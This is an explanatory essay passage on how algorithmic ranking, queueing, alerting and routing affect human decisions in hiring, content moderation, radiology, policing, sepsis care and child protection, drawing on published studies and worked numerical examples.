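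*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, found that 90% of the judges studied did worse than an algorithm when they overrode it in bail decisions, while the other 10% did better on both accuracy and fairness. Judges decide about one defendant at a time rather than choosing from a list, but the finding suggests that an employer should check whose overrides help before encouraging or forbidding all overrides.

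Unlike the inspectors, who made their own choices before they saw the algorithms' suggestions, recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, see the suggestions first. When a recruiter starts work on a vacancy, the software recommends 100 candidates from a database of more than 180,000 resumes. The recruiter can use the list or skip it, and can then search the database and add anyone. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, compared the results for 58,765 vacancies between April 2023 and July 2025. They divided the rate at which recruiters contacted women by the rate for men, so 1 means parity and a lower number means that women were contacted at a lower rate.

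| Who chose the candidates | Women's rate divided by men's |
| --- | --- |
| Software alone (its top choices, with no human involved) | 0.699 |
| Recruiters who skipped the list | 0.813 |
| Recruiters who used the list, all contacts | 0.854 |
| of which, candidates taken from the list | 0.791 |
| of which, candidates found by searching afterward | 0.876 |

The recruiters clearly improved on the software's top choices, but it is less clear that seeing the list helped them. They chose when to use it, often based on how hard the vacancy looked or which industry it was in, so the vacancies where they used it may differ from the others in ways that also affect the gender balance. Kaya and Bogers also report an improvement of 0.063 over recruiters who skipped the list, but the averages in the table differ by only 0.041. The comparison is with everyone in the database, not with the people qualified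 for each job, so a ratio below 1 doesn't by itself show bias.

It is also unclear how recruiters could correct the balance, since Jobindex hides candidates' names, photographs and gender. The researchers suggest that recruiters may be aiming for diversity, consciously or not. Other resume details might reveal gender, or the candidates recruiters prefer for other reasons may include more women than those the software ranks highest.

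These studies seem to conflict, since people copied the AI in one experiment and largely ignored it in the city pilot. Three differences probably explain most of this:

- **When people formed their own view.** The inspectors had already chosen and could recognize their own restaurants on the list. In the resume experiment, participants saw the candidates and the AI's opinion together.
- **How much they examined.** Participants in the resume experiment had about a minute for each qualified candidate. Jobindex recruiters saw an average of 106 search entries per vacancy and opened about 24 full resumes, and the women's ratio rose between the candidates they saw and the ones they contacted.
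- **Whether they could add names.** The experiment's participants had to pick from the same five people. The inspectors' own choices were already on the list, and Jobindex recruiters could search for more.

This reading is only plausible, because the studies also differ in subjects, stakes and measures, and no experiment here varied these conditions one at a time.

On every count except reading time, the hiring manager is closer to the participants in the resume experiment than to the inspectors. She has not seen the applicants before the ranker orders them, and she can't add anyone. Reading all fifty applications in random order, with the scores hidden, would remove most of the influence of position and labels, but it would not change which fifty the ranker chose.

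A right to search would help with that, but she would still depend on rankers. The Jobindex recruiters who skipped the recommendations still used a search engine, which determined the results for each query. Among the candidates they saw, the women's ratio was 0.687, slightly worse than the 0.699 among the software's top recommendations. The recruiters did gain the power to write their own query, and to write another when they didn't like the results.

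## How queues settle cases by making them wait

Unlike the ranker in the hiring example, which drops 950 people, a hospital or a complaints office usually keeps every case on its list until a person gets to it, and software only chooses which one comes next. Such an office never formally refuses a case, but a case that always has others ahead of it can wait until the answer no longer matters. By then, the tenant who complained about the heating has moved out, or the reported post has reached everyone it was going to reach.

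### What priority costs the cases behind it

Suppose a complaints office has one investigator, who spends an average of one day on each case. Urgent complaints take up 45% of her working time and ordinary ones 50%, leaving 5% spare. She finishes each case before starting another, then takes the oldest urgent case, and turns to ordinary cases only when no urgent ones are waiting.

Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices*, give a formula for the average wait in this kind of queue. They work at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and use it for radiology. Suppose that cases arrive at random, that both kinds take equally long on average, and that review times follow an exponential distribution, with many short reviews and a few very long ones. The formula then reduces to two lines:

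- urgent wait = t ÷ (1 − u)
- ordinary wait = t ÷ [(1 − u) × (1 − t)]

In these formulas, u is the share of her time that urgent work takes, t is the share that all work takes, and waits are measured in average reviews. The numerator t is the average time left on the case in hand when a new one arrives. Dividing by 1 − u accounts for the urgent cases already waiting. The second division is there because an ordinary case also waits for earlier ordinary cases and for urgent ones that arrive later and overtake it.

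With these numbers, an urgent complaint waits 0.95 ÷ 0.55, or about 1.7 working days. An ordinary one waits 0.95 ÷ (0.55 × 0.05), or about 34.5 working days (roughly seven weeks). If she took complaints in order of arrival, each would wait 0.95 ÷ 0.05, or 19 working days (nearly four weeks).

The average wait over all cases is 19 either way, because sorting them gives the investigator no extra time. Sorting only shifts waiting from one group to the other. If the software wrongly labels a complaint as ordinary, that complaint waits twenty times as long as it should.

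The waits also depend heavily on how much work is urgent. In this table, ordinary work stays at 50% of her time:

| Urgent work | Urgent wait | Ordinary wait | Wait if first come, first served |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 1.1 | 5.7 | 4 |
| 45% | 1.7 | 34.5 | 19 |
| 48% | 1.9 | 94.2 | 49 |
| 50% | 2.0 | grows without limit | grows without limit |

When urgent work rises from 45% to 48%, the wait for ordinary cases nearly triples. At 50%, the ordinary backlog never levels off, and an ordinary complaint's chance of a timely answer keeps falling. A manager who tracks only urgent cases would see their wait rise from 1.7 to 2.0 reviews and might not notice a problem.

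### What a fair order would be

First come, first served is an agenda rule too. It works well when cases are alike and waiting hurts everyone about equally. Otherwise it can put a dripping tap ahead of a burst pipe if the tap's owner called first. It also favors people who hear about a scheme early or can be at a computer when applications open.

Queueing theory has a standard alternative, the cμ rule, which divides the harm a case does per day of delay by the time needed to review it, and takes the case with the highest score first. Suppose complaint A does 6 units of harm for each day it waits and takes three days to investigate, while complaint B does 3 units and takes one day. A scores 2 and B scores 3, so B goes first. A then waits one day, which does 6 units of harm. In the other order, B would wait three days, which would do 9.

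The rule minimizes total harm if the estimates are right and harm builds up steadily. It depends on the harm caused by delay, which can differ from severity. A grave case that nobody can help gains nothing from going first. The rule can also leave a slow, mildly harmful case at the back forever, and many people would accept somewhat more total harm to limit how long anyone waits. Software can apply either policy, but somebody has to choose one and decide what counts as harm.

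### Reports that expire

Social media companies order their queues roughly by how much harm a delay would cause. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, ranks content for human review by signals that include how severe the suspected violation is and how fast the content is spreading. It has also listed the likelihood that the content breaks a rule. Together, these signals give a rough estimate of that harm. They work less well for a threat seen by only forty people who all know the victim.

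A report that ranks too low can expire before anyone reviews it. CYRILLA, a database of digital-rights law, summarizes a case in which a user reported a Facebook post three times in February 2023 for inciting violence. The post had been up for nearly two years and had about 20,000 views. Meta told the Oversight Board, an independent body it funds to review its moderation decisions, that it automatically closes reports no one reviews within 48 hours. The user's reports were closed this way, and the post stayed up until the user appealed to the Board.

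Suppose 1,000 reports arrive each day and moderators can read 300. They read the 300 that score highest, and the other 700 expire two days later. The backlog would otherwise grow by 700 a day, but expiry holds it at about 1,400, so a manager who tracks its length would see no sign of trouble. Extending the limit to four days would double the backlog, but moderators would still read 300 a day. As with a top-k list, a report's chances depend on what else arrives, so one that moderators would read on a quiet Sunday might expire during an election.

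Closing a report unread is a nondecision in Bachrach and Baratz's sense. No moderator found the post acceptable, but the result for the person who reported it is the same as if one had. A platform could at least record "closed unread" separately from "reviewed, no violation."

User reports have mattered more since January 2025, when Meta announced that it would focus automated scanning on illegal and high-severity violations and act on less severe ones only after someone reported them. A queue ordered by severity puts those reports near the back. That April, the Oversight Board criticized the changes as hasty and asked Meta to assess whether relying less on automated detection would affect countries unevenly.

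### Cross-check

Meta also ran a separate queue, called cross-check, for prominent accounts. Normally, Meta removes a post once its systems or moderators find that it breaks the rules, but if the account was on the cross-check list, the post stayed up until more reviewers had looked at it. The list covered millions of accounts, according to Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board finds cross-check puts 'business concerns' ahead of human rights*.

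Meta gave listed users' posts a second review to avoid removing them by mistake. When the Oversight Board examined the program, Meta was making about 100 million attempts to enforce its rules every day, so even a 1% error rate would mean a million mistakes daily, and wrongly deleting a head of government's post is a serious one. But the Board found in 2022 that a decision on a listed user's content took more than five days on average, which gave a harmful post time to do most of its damage. In one case, a Brazilian soccer star posted intimate images of another person without consent. The video stayed online for over a day and drew 56 million views, according to press reports cited in the Oversight Board's *Q2 2023 Transparency Report*. Meta blamed the delay on a review backlog.

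Platformer's *The real scandal inside Facebook's cross-check program* quotes an earlier, blunter internal review from 2019, which found that favoritism toward these users was widespread and "not publicly defensible."

Delay hurts an ordinary user who has reported a post and helps a prominent user whose post is waiting for a second review, because both posts stay up until someone decides. What happens to a post in the meantime matters much as the fallback does in Romer and Rosenthal's model. If Meta had hidden posts suspected of serious violations while reviewers checked them, a backlog would have hurt the prominent users, who would probably have pressed Meta to clear it.

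In a March 2023 update to Clegg (2021), *Requesting Oversight Board Guidance on Our Cross-Check System*, Meta said it was implementing 11 of the Board's 32 recommendations in full and 15 in part, was still assessing one, and would take no further action on five. It later reported that it had cleared the backlogs of potentially violating content. The program also has its own ranker. Meta renamed the program's secondary review in April 2024.

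### Cases the software fails to flag

Radiologists work through a list of scans, and software can move those that look urgent to the front. By late 2025, the FDA had cleared more than 87 such triage devices, most of which look for a single condition.

AI triage tools save the most time when radiologists are busy, because reordering a queue only helps when scans are waiting. Thompson, Fergus and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time*, studied software that flags blood clots in the lungs at a University of Chicago hospital. During working hours, the average time to a report for patients with clots fell from 68.9 minutes to 46.7. On nights and weekends, when scans arrived more slowly, it fell from 44.8 to 42.0, which could easily be chance. This was a before-and-after comparison, and the researchers dropped about a third of the scans because the recorded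 scan time came after the report. But a queueing model based on the hospital's workload predicted savings of about 30 minutes and 2 minutes, which roughly matched the observed 22 and 3.

Clots were present in only 0.3% of the scans those radiologists read, so moving those scans forward delayed other patients little. The delay is longer when the target is more common or the device raises many false alarms. Mastrianni and colleagues simulated a radiologist reading brain scans with software that flagged blocked arteries but did not look for bleeding under the skull. Reports came faster for patients with blocked arteries and slower for patients with bleeds. When the software flagged scans very readily, the extra wait for bleeds reached about 50 minutes. The time saved per blockage was greater than the time lost per bleed, but the simulation had about four times as many bleeds, so the total delay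 could match the total time saved.

The patient at greatest risk has the condition that the software looks for and misses. Under first come, first served, a missed case keeps its turn, but in a sorted queue it goes behind every flagged one. Baltruschat, Steinmeister and colleagues (2020), in *Smart chest X-ray worklist prioritization using artificial intelligence*, simulated about a million chest X-rays using arrival and reporting times from a Hamburg hospital. For pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, the results were:

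| Order of the list | Average time to report (minutes) | Longest time to report (minutes) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First come, first served | 80 | 890 |
| Sorted by software | 36 | 1,178 |
| Sorted, with software set to miss fewer cases | 37 | 1,293 |
| Sorted, with a maximum wait | 39 | 979 |

The software missed 18% of collapsed lungs at its first setting and 5% at the second, more sensitive one. The longest wait still increased, because the second setting also flagged 20% of the X-rays without a collapsed lung, and the remaining missed cases had to wait behind all of those. Setting a maximum wait, after which an X-ray moved to the front whatever the software had found, shortened the longest wait but added about three minutes to the average. The longest wait was still above 890 minutes, and for most other findings it was more than a third longer than under first come, first served. Each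 longest wait is the single worst case in a million, so these figures are less stable than the averages.

Meta's 48-hour rule is also a time limit, but it closes overdue cases, whereas the limit in Hamburg's simulation moves them to the front.

A low miss rate can still mean many missed patients. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, a 2026 study from Greater Manchester, found a way of grouping the software's findings that flagged 95.87% of lung cancers. This grouping would miss about 53 of the 1,282 cancers in the sample, all of which were visible on the X-ray. It would also flag about a fifth of patients without lung cancer, moving them to the front of the queue. The study's negative predictive value of 99.95% means that about one unflagged patient in 2,000 has cancer, which sounds reassuring mainly because the disease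 is rare.

Human sorting also leaves some cancer patients waiting. *Artificial Intelligence-Based Triage and Diagnostic Support for Gastric Biopsies* examined 848 stomach biopsies in Wales and found that existing triage had put six of the 40 cancers in the routine queue, where the median wait at one site was 26 working days. In a simulation, software flagged all 40 on the first day, with 23 false alarms. Forty cancers are too few to show that the software would never miss one.

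The strongest evidence on whether sorting helps patients comes from the LungIMPACT trial, reported in *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026). Five English hospital trusts switched AI prioritization on or off at random by day for 93,326 chest X-rays requested by family doctors. Radiologists could see the AI's findings whether prioritization was on or off, so the trial tested only the sorting. Prioritization cut the median time to a report from 47.0 hours to 34.1. But the median time to a CT scan was 53 days in both groups, and the median time to a lung cancer diagnosis was 44 days with prioritization and 46 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers advised against using worklist prioritization in this setting.

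The wait for a CT, rather than for the report, was probably what held these patients up. In April 2025, patients in England waited a median of 15 days for a chest CT, so saving 13 hours on the report mostly got them into that queue sooner. In an earlier trial by the same team, radiographers read X-rays immediately and sent suspicious cases for a same-day CT, which cut the median time to diagnosis from 63 days to 32. Some of the 13 hours may also have come from making other patients wait longer, since X-rays from the days with prioritization could overtake scans that were already waiting.

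After the trial, the researchers looked at all 558 patients who turned out to have lung cancer. The median time to diagnosis was 38 days when both the AI and the human reader had called the X-ray abnormal, and 177 days for the 33 patients whose X-rays both had called normal. Sorting did not cause that gap, because the figures pool both trial groups and some of those tumors may have been impossible to see. For the 22 patients whose X-rays only the human reader had called abnormal, the median was 50 days. A radiologist who eventually reads the whole list can still catch what the software missed, but not if low-priority cases expire before anyone reads them.

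### Alerts that crowd out other work

Software can also lengthen a queue by adding cases to it. ShotSpotter, sold by SoundThinking, uses microphones on buildings and streetlights to detect gunfire. A reviewer at the company checks each recording, and dispatchers then send police. Chicago introduced the system in 12 of its 22 police districts in 2017 and 2018. It gave the alerts the same priority as the most urgent 911 calls, which concern an imminent threat of death, injury or major property damage.

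*The Unintended Consequences of Policing Technology* (Topper and Ferrazares, 2026) uses the system's staggered introduction to compare districts that had it with those that did not yet have it or never got it. In districts with the system, dispatchers took 22% longer to send an officer to urgent calls unrelated to gunfire, officers arrived 13% later, and the chance of an arrest fell by 9%. In the 2024 draft, the delays were roughly one minute in dispatch and two in arrival. About 3% of urgent calls led to an arrest, so a 9% fall means about three fewer arrests per thousand calls.

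The caller reporting a break-in still had top priority, but more cases now had it too. Each day, alerts led to about 70 dispatches across the city and took about 75 hours of officers' time. In the draft, delays were longer on days with fewer officers on duty and at times of day with more alerts, as the queue formula would predict. Officers did not record an arrival time for 45% of calls, so the dispatch figure is more reliable than the arrival figure. The estimates also changed when the researchers left out the districts that never got the system.

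Chicago switched the sensors off in September 2024. The UChicago Justice Project's *Chicago After Shotspotter* reported that responses to urgent calls other than gunshots then became 4.2 minutes faster in areas that had had sensors, about twice the improvement elsewhere. The company SoundThinking objected in *Evaluating Gunshot Detection Technology Impact Requires the Right Measures* that this compared summer with winter, that the other areas had much less gunfire, and that nobody had peer-reviewed the work. These objections are fair. SoundThinking also claimed that a year-on-year comparison would show almost no effect, but the one on the project's site shows an improvement of 2.36 minutes in the former sensor areas and 1.10 elsewhere. The gap of a little over a minute is consistent with Topper and Ferrazares's result but is weak evidence by itself.

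SoundThinking's stronger argument is that these figures leave out the people the system is meant to help. The company cites research finding that only about 12% of gunfire leads to a 911 call, and a Kansas City study in which alerts came an average of 93 seconds before the first call. It also cites a University of Chicago Crime Lab estimate, published as a newspaper op-ed, that the system probably saved about 85 lives a year in Chicago. Topper and Ferrazares's draft found no significant change in gun victimization. Both findings can be true, because faster help could save some people who are shot without preventing any shootings.

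The city therefore had to weigh a gunshot victim nobody had called about against a caller who was already waiting. Giving the alerts top priority put both in the same queue, and on nights when few officers were on duty, some callers waited longer.

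## How overloaded reviewers come to follow the triage score

Chicago police officers spent time on gunshot alerts whether or not anyone had been shot. The time worth spending on alerts depends on what share of them are real, and that share is often far lower than people would expect from the software's accuracy.

### Why most alerts are false

Suppose an office receives 10,000 cases, and 1% of them involve the fraud, illness or danger its software looks for. The software catches 90% of those cases and wrongly flags 5% of the others, which produces 90 correct alerts and 495 false ones. Although the software classifies about 95% of all cases correctly, about 85% of the alerts a reviewer reads are false.

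If the software caught all 100 real cases, the share of its alerts that are real would rise only to 17%. Halving the false alarms instead would raise it to 27%. The share depends even more on how common real cases are. If 10% of the cases were real, the same software's alerts would be right 67% of the time. A product that works well in one office can therefore produce mostly false alerts in another where real cases are rarer.

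Bank staff who look for money laundering and security teams who look for intruders are often searching for something very rare. Suppose 100 of a million payments are criminal. Software that caught 90 of them and wrongly flagged only 0.5% of the rest would produce about 5,090 alerts, and fewer than 2% of those alerts would point to criminal payments.

Alert fatigue is the decline in attention that occurs when people receive many alerts and most are false. In the first example, a reviewer opens eleven false alerts for every two real ones, so she has good reason to spend less time on the next, and she will then miss some of the real ones.

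### Why agreeing is cheaper

If a careful check takes 20 minutes, the 585 alerts need 195 hours. A reviewer with 40 hours has about four minutes for each, enough to read the score and a summary but not the file. She will tend to give whichever answer takes less effort, so she will dismiss too many alerts if dismissing one takes a single click. If the score comes with a proposed decision and she must justify departing from it, she will accept too many of the proposals. Either way, nobody examines the 9,415 cases without an alert, ten of which are real.

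The time it takes to disagree with a triage score can limit how often a reviewer does so. Suppose she must confirm or change the score on 200 files in an eight-hour day. Confirming a score takes one minute, while changing one takes 15 because she has to find evidence and write down a reason. Confirming every score would take 200 minutes, leaving 280. Each change takes 14 extra minutes, so she can change at most 20 scores, or 10% of the files. If her load doubles to 400 files, she has 80 minutes left and can change at most five, just over 1%. Her override rate (the share of the system's outputs that she changes) has fallen by almost nine-tenths, though the scores are no more accurate than before.

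A reviewer may also worry about blame. If she overrides the score and is wrong, her name and reasons are on the record, but if she accepts a bad score, she can share the blame. When reviewers have enough files and worry enough about blame, the office in effect delegates the decision to the system without anyone having to choose to do so.

### Sepsis alerts

Sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, is a leading cause of death in American hospitals, and early treatment can save lives. In 2018, Epic Systems, a medical-records software company, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it, but it later did poorly in several outside tests, including a widely reported one at the University of Michigan in 2021. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, a test in two county emergency departments, found that the alerts missed too many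 cases and were about as good as random alerts at not flagging patients without sepsis.

Michigan had already paused the alerts in April 2020, less than a month after admitting its first Covid patient, because nurses reported getting too many alerts. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* points out that the pandemic could have made the model less accurate by changing the mix of patients, but also that accurate alerts can disrupt an understaffed ward.

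Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems. They set the alert threshold at each system so that the model caught 60% of the patients who developed sepsis. The new version did better than the old one at all four. Between 13% and 26% of the patients it flagged developed sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the old version.

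Two of the sites show how much the base rate matters. At MetroHealth in Cleveland, the model wrongly flagged 4% of patients without sepsis, against 12% at Oregon Health & Science University in Portland. Yet flagged patients were less likely to have sepsis in Cleveland (20%) than in Portland (26%), because sepsis was more than three times as common among Portland's patients.

Counting each patient once also makes the alerts look more accurate than they would seem to staff on a ward. The model scores every patient every 15 minutes, but under this method a patient flagged on Monday who develops sepsis on Thursday counts as a success. When Wong and colleagues instead checked whether sepsis followed each high score within four hours, only 2% to 4% of the scores were right. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, a separate test of the same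 version, found a similar drop, from 14.5% correct when counting flagged patients to about 4% when counting scores. At that rate, staff would get roughly 24 false alerts for every true one, which the paper describes as unsustainable in routine care.

The alerts may still be worth having because, for the patients it caught, the model typically crossed the threshold 1.4 to 7.1 hours before clinicians first ordered the tests or antibiotics that suggest they suspected sepsis. These studies measured how many alerts clinicians would get, not how clinicians' attention changed, so the nurses' complaints in Michigan are more direct evidence of fatigue. In August 2025, Epic reported that 731 hospitals were using the second version and more than 100 health care organizations were still using the first.

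### What a low override rate can mean

In Spain, police use a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that a man will attack a woman again after she reports him for domestic violence. The police fill in a questionnaire, and the software uses the answers to assign a risk level, which an officer can change. According to AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence*, at the highest level police may give the woman an alarm button, track the man's movements or guard her house. The level also affects how often they check on her, and prosecutors and judges receive the score.

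Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) reports that officers left the score unchanged 95% of the time. That figure comes from a 2014 study, which predates VioGén's redesign, so it is weak evidence about current practice. Eticas is an algorithm-auditing firm, and the Interior Ministry never took up its offer to examine the system from the inside. Eticas concluded that officers were deferring to the system instead of using their own judgment, and cited other research suggesting that they question it less as their workload grows.

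The 95% figure alone cannot establish that. Suppose officers change 50 of 1,000 scores. They may have checked every file and corrected all 50 wrong scores. Or 200 scores may have been wrong and officers checked only one file in four, leaving 150 women with the wrong level of protection.

At one point, the Eticas report also refers to 95% of officers instead of 95% of scores, which is a different claim. If every officer changed one score in twenty, 95% of scores would go unchanged, but no officer would be accepting every score.

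Deaths are hard to interpret too. Public alarm grew in Spain when people learned that many of the women killed had been rated low or medium risk. That is a good reason to investigate, but if most women who report violence receive those ratings, some women with those ratings will be killed even if the score is fairly accurate.

Poland had a similar argument about the software that its employment offices adopted in 2014. The software sorted unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could get. Clerks could change a profile, but critics complained that they hardly ever did. As in Spain, the critics needed a count of the wrong profiles that clerks had left unchanged. The government has since dropped the system.

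In *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making*, Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues (2024) found, using a standard dataset, that overseers could affect the results considerably even when they could change only a limited number of recommendations. Suppose an employment office handles 5,000 people, has 50 training places, and lets its staff change 1% of the software's recommendations. Those 50 changes are enough to take 25 of the places from people the software chose and give them to 25 others.

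A high override rate doesn't prove that reviewers are checking carefully either. Most of the bail judges described earlier did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. To learn whether reviewers add anything, an organization needs to know whether they disagree with the score more often when it is wrong.

### Hotline workers who noticed bad scores

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, allowed researchers to check this. The county's child-protection hotline takes about 15,000 calls a year, according to *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021). For each call, a worker decides whether to send an investigator to the family. Since August 2016, the county has given workers a score from 1 to 20 based on hundreds of data points about the family. During the period studied, calls with a high enough predicted risk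 of foster care were labeled "mandatory", and workers needed a supervisor's approval to decline to investigate them.

For a time, the system used incorrect values for some of the data, often zeros, so some workers saw the wrong score. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared the workers' decisions with both the scores shown and the recalculated ones.

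The workers had not been ignoring the tool. They investigated about 45% of cases before and after it arrived, but among cases that met the standard for the mandatory label, the share rose from 58% to 71%. They did not follow it blindly either:

| What the worker saw | Share investigated |
| --- | --- |
| All cases labeled mandatory | 66% |
| Cases labeled mandatory by mistake | 57% |
| Score of 11 to 15 that should have been higher | almost 60% |
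| Other scores of 11 to 15 | around 30% |

The workers seem to have been right to worry about the families whose scores were too low. After investigating, the county offered services to more than half of those families, compared with 15% of the other families it investigated in the same score range.

Workers were worse at spotting scores that were too high. Except in the top band, they investigated families with inflated scores about as often as families whose scores were right. Even in the top band, they investigated most of the cases placed there by mistake. Most of the errors were small, though, and nobody knows what the workers would have done on the same calls without a score.

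De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest some reasons why these workers resisted. They had information from the call, which the score didn't use, and could look up the family's records themselves. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. New staff who have always had a score might not do as well.

The county later made it easier to agree with the score. *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024), from its human services department, describes software that presets the decision to "investigate" for high-risk cases and "don't investigate" for low-risk ones. Supervisors can change the preset answer, and the department reports that they regularly do, but only disagreeing requires a deliberate act.

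Cheng, Stapleton and others argued in a 2022 paper that Allegheny's workers, by overriding the score, also reduced the racial disparities it would have produced. After the county sent them corrected data, Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues repeated the analysis in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (2022). Under a rule based on the score alone, the county would have investigated 67.9% of Black children and 50.0% of White children, a gap of 17.9 percentage points. Workers using the score investigated 50.2% and 43.1%, a gap of 7.1 points.

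That supports the original paper's main claim, but the gap was already 7.8 points before the tool was introduced, so the workers mostly kept the score from widening it. The score-only rule would also have investigated more children of both races, so the two gaps reflect different thresholds for investigation. The first version of the analysis found the score more accurate than the workers, but in the corrected data the score was right 48.4% of the time and the workers 50.4%. Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion about which was more accurate.

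### A trial in Colorado

The best evidence on whether a score helps comes from *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025), an experiment in a large Colorado county. It randomly assigned the families of 4,681 reported children to have a risk score either shown to or hidden from the workers handling their cases. Teams of about five social workers discussed each report and chose which families to investigate. The score predicted whether the county would place the child in foster care within two years. It relied mostly on the family's past contact with child protection and did not use the new allegation. Consulting the score was optional, but the teams' notes show they did so in at least 73% of cases.

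Children whose teams could see the score had fewer later hospital visits associated with abuse and neglect. A combined index of these visits fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). Injury admissions fell by 21%, from about 17 per 100 children to 13, though the evidence for this is weaker (p = 0.068). The score failed to load in 11% of the cases assigned to have it, and those children did no better than the comparison group. This suggests the benefit came from the score itself, not just from taking part in a trial.

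Teams with the score did not investigate more families than teams without it, nor did they investigate high-scoring children more often. An agency that judged the tool by how often staff agreed with it would have concluded that the tool had no effect. The teams improved by choosing better among children with similar scores. Investigators found existing injuries in about 11% of the children they visited when teams had the score, compared with 6% when they did not. Among children who scored 20 and were not investigated, later harm was close to the county average when teams had the score and well above it when they did not.

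A possible explanation comes from the notes. When the score was available, teams wrote more often about custody, siblings and what had changed since earlier reports. Grimon and Mills think the score saved teams from piecing together the family's history and left them more attention for the new allegation. The gains were concentrated in complicated cases, such as those with uncertainty in the notes.

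The paper also claims that people using the score did better than the score would have done alone. That comparison is simulated, because the law did not allow the county to leave the decision to software, and under realistic assumptions the difference in children's health was too small to distinguish from chance. The evidence for this claim is therefore weaker than the evidence that the score helped the teams.

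Workers can also get good results by moving toward the score. Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, ran a randomized evaluation of 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County. Supervisors who could see a score increased foster-care placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk and changed little for the others. Later reports of maltreatment fell, and racial disparities did not appear to widen. Reports of maltreatment are a noisier measure of harm than hospital records, and in Colorado they did not fall significantly even though hospital visits did.

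These teams had much more time and information than the reviewer with four minutes per alert. About a quarter of the Colorado discussions with reliable timings lasted 15 minutes or more, and the teams also had the new allegation, which the score left out. A VioGén officer works with a score built from a questionnaire the police have just completed, so the officer may have less other information to weigh against it. That probably explains some of the difference, though the studies used different measures and nobody has compared the settings directly.

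### Testing the remedies

The simplest remedy is to send fewer alerts. In the first example, suppose a stricter cut-off catches 70 of the 100 real cases and wrongly flags 1% of the others. The reviewer now gets 169 alerts, 41% of them real. In 40 hours she can check 120 alerts properly, and she finds about 50 real cases. If she had checked 120 of the original 585 at random, she would have found about 18. The stricter cut-off misses 30 real cases instead of 10, but she finds more real cases overall because she has time to check most of the alerts. She would do at least as well by working through the longer list in order of score, if she checked each alert as carefully, and in a quiet week she could continue further down the list.

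Hospitals can also silence repeated alerts, as Wong and colleagues recommend. A patient whose score stays above the threshold all day could set off 96 alerts, and an eight-hour silence after each one would cut that to three. This reduces interruptions, but the system still flags the same patients, and at the four health systems at least 74% of them never developed sepsis. The study estimated the number of alerts but did not test whether nurses responded better to those that remained.

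Another proposal is to have reviewers record their own judgment before they see the score. The Colorado teams came close to this by reading the whole allegation aloud before anyone looked up the number. The city restaurant inspectors, who had already chosen where to go, also kept largely to their own choices. But neither study varied the order, so neither shows that the order made the difference.

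Recording a reviewer's judgment before she sees the score also shows how often she gives way to it, which a low override rate can hide. Suppose she judges 200 cases, differs from the score on 40, and gives way on 36 of those once she sees it. Her override rate is 2%, which could suggest that the score is excellent, but she abandoned her own view in 90% of the disagreements. The office would still have to find out whether she or the score was right in those 36 cases. She has to read each file properly to form a first judgment, so an office short of time could record these judgments only for a sample of cases.

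Planting test cases with wrong scores is a direct way to measure whether reviewers catch errors. The Allegheny fault created such a test by accident, but De-Arteaga and colleagues note that deliberately showing workers wrong scores about real families would be unethical. An office can instead use invented files or closed cases with known outcomes. It needs a fair number of them, because a reviewer who catches 4 bad scores out of 20 might have a true catch rate anywhere from about 6% to 44%. The files also have to look like ordinary work, or reviewers will learn to spot the tests and save their attention for those.

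## How routing chooses who decides

The outcome of a case depends partly on who gets it, such as a Colorado team with time to discuss the family or a reviewer with four minutes per alert. A ranker affects whether and how soon somebody looks at a case. Routing assigns the case to a particular person, team or machine, and so determines how much expertise and authority the decision-maker has. A complaint may reach the top of a queue within minutes, but if the clerk handling it can refund only $50, the customer won't get back the $400 she lost.

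### Differences between decision-makers

Offices that assign cases at random show how much the choice of decision-maker matters. Each decision-maker receives a similar mix of cases, so large gaps between their results come from the decision-makers themselves. *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) reported that Colombians seeking asylum at the Miami immigration court had a 5% chance of success before one judge and an 88% chance before another. *Does Disability Insurance Receipt Discourage Work?* (Maestas, Mullen and Strand, 2013) used similar differences among the examiners who decide American disability claims to estimate that the result depended on the examiner for about 23% of applicants.

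Specialists reading scans also differ, but usually less. *Automated detection of intracranial large vessel occlusions using Viz.ai software* (Karamchandani, Helms and colleagues, 2022) cites a comparison in which neurologists and neuroradiologists agreed closely on most blocked brain arteries but poorly on blockages at one location.

A router can turn such differences into a disparity between groups. Suppose one officer grants 30% of appeals and another grants 60%, and both treat all neighborhoods alike. If software sends the stricter officer 80% of the appeals from the north side and 20% of those from the south side, and sends the rest to the other officer, north-side residents will win 36% of their appeals and south-side residents 54%, even if their cases are equally good. The software might divide the appeals this way for a sensible reason, such as the languages the officers speak.

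### When the machine keeps the case

Computer scientists call the choice of whether a machine or a person decides a case algorithmic triage, or learning to defer. In *Reinforcement Learning Under Algorithmic Triage* (2021), a triage policy determines whether the model or the human decides, and when. The basic rule is to send a case to a person when the machine's expected loss exceeds the person's expected loss plus the cost of the person's time.

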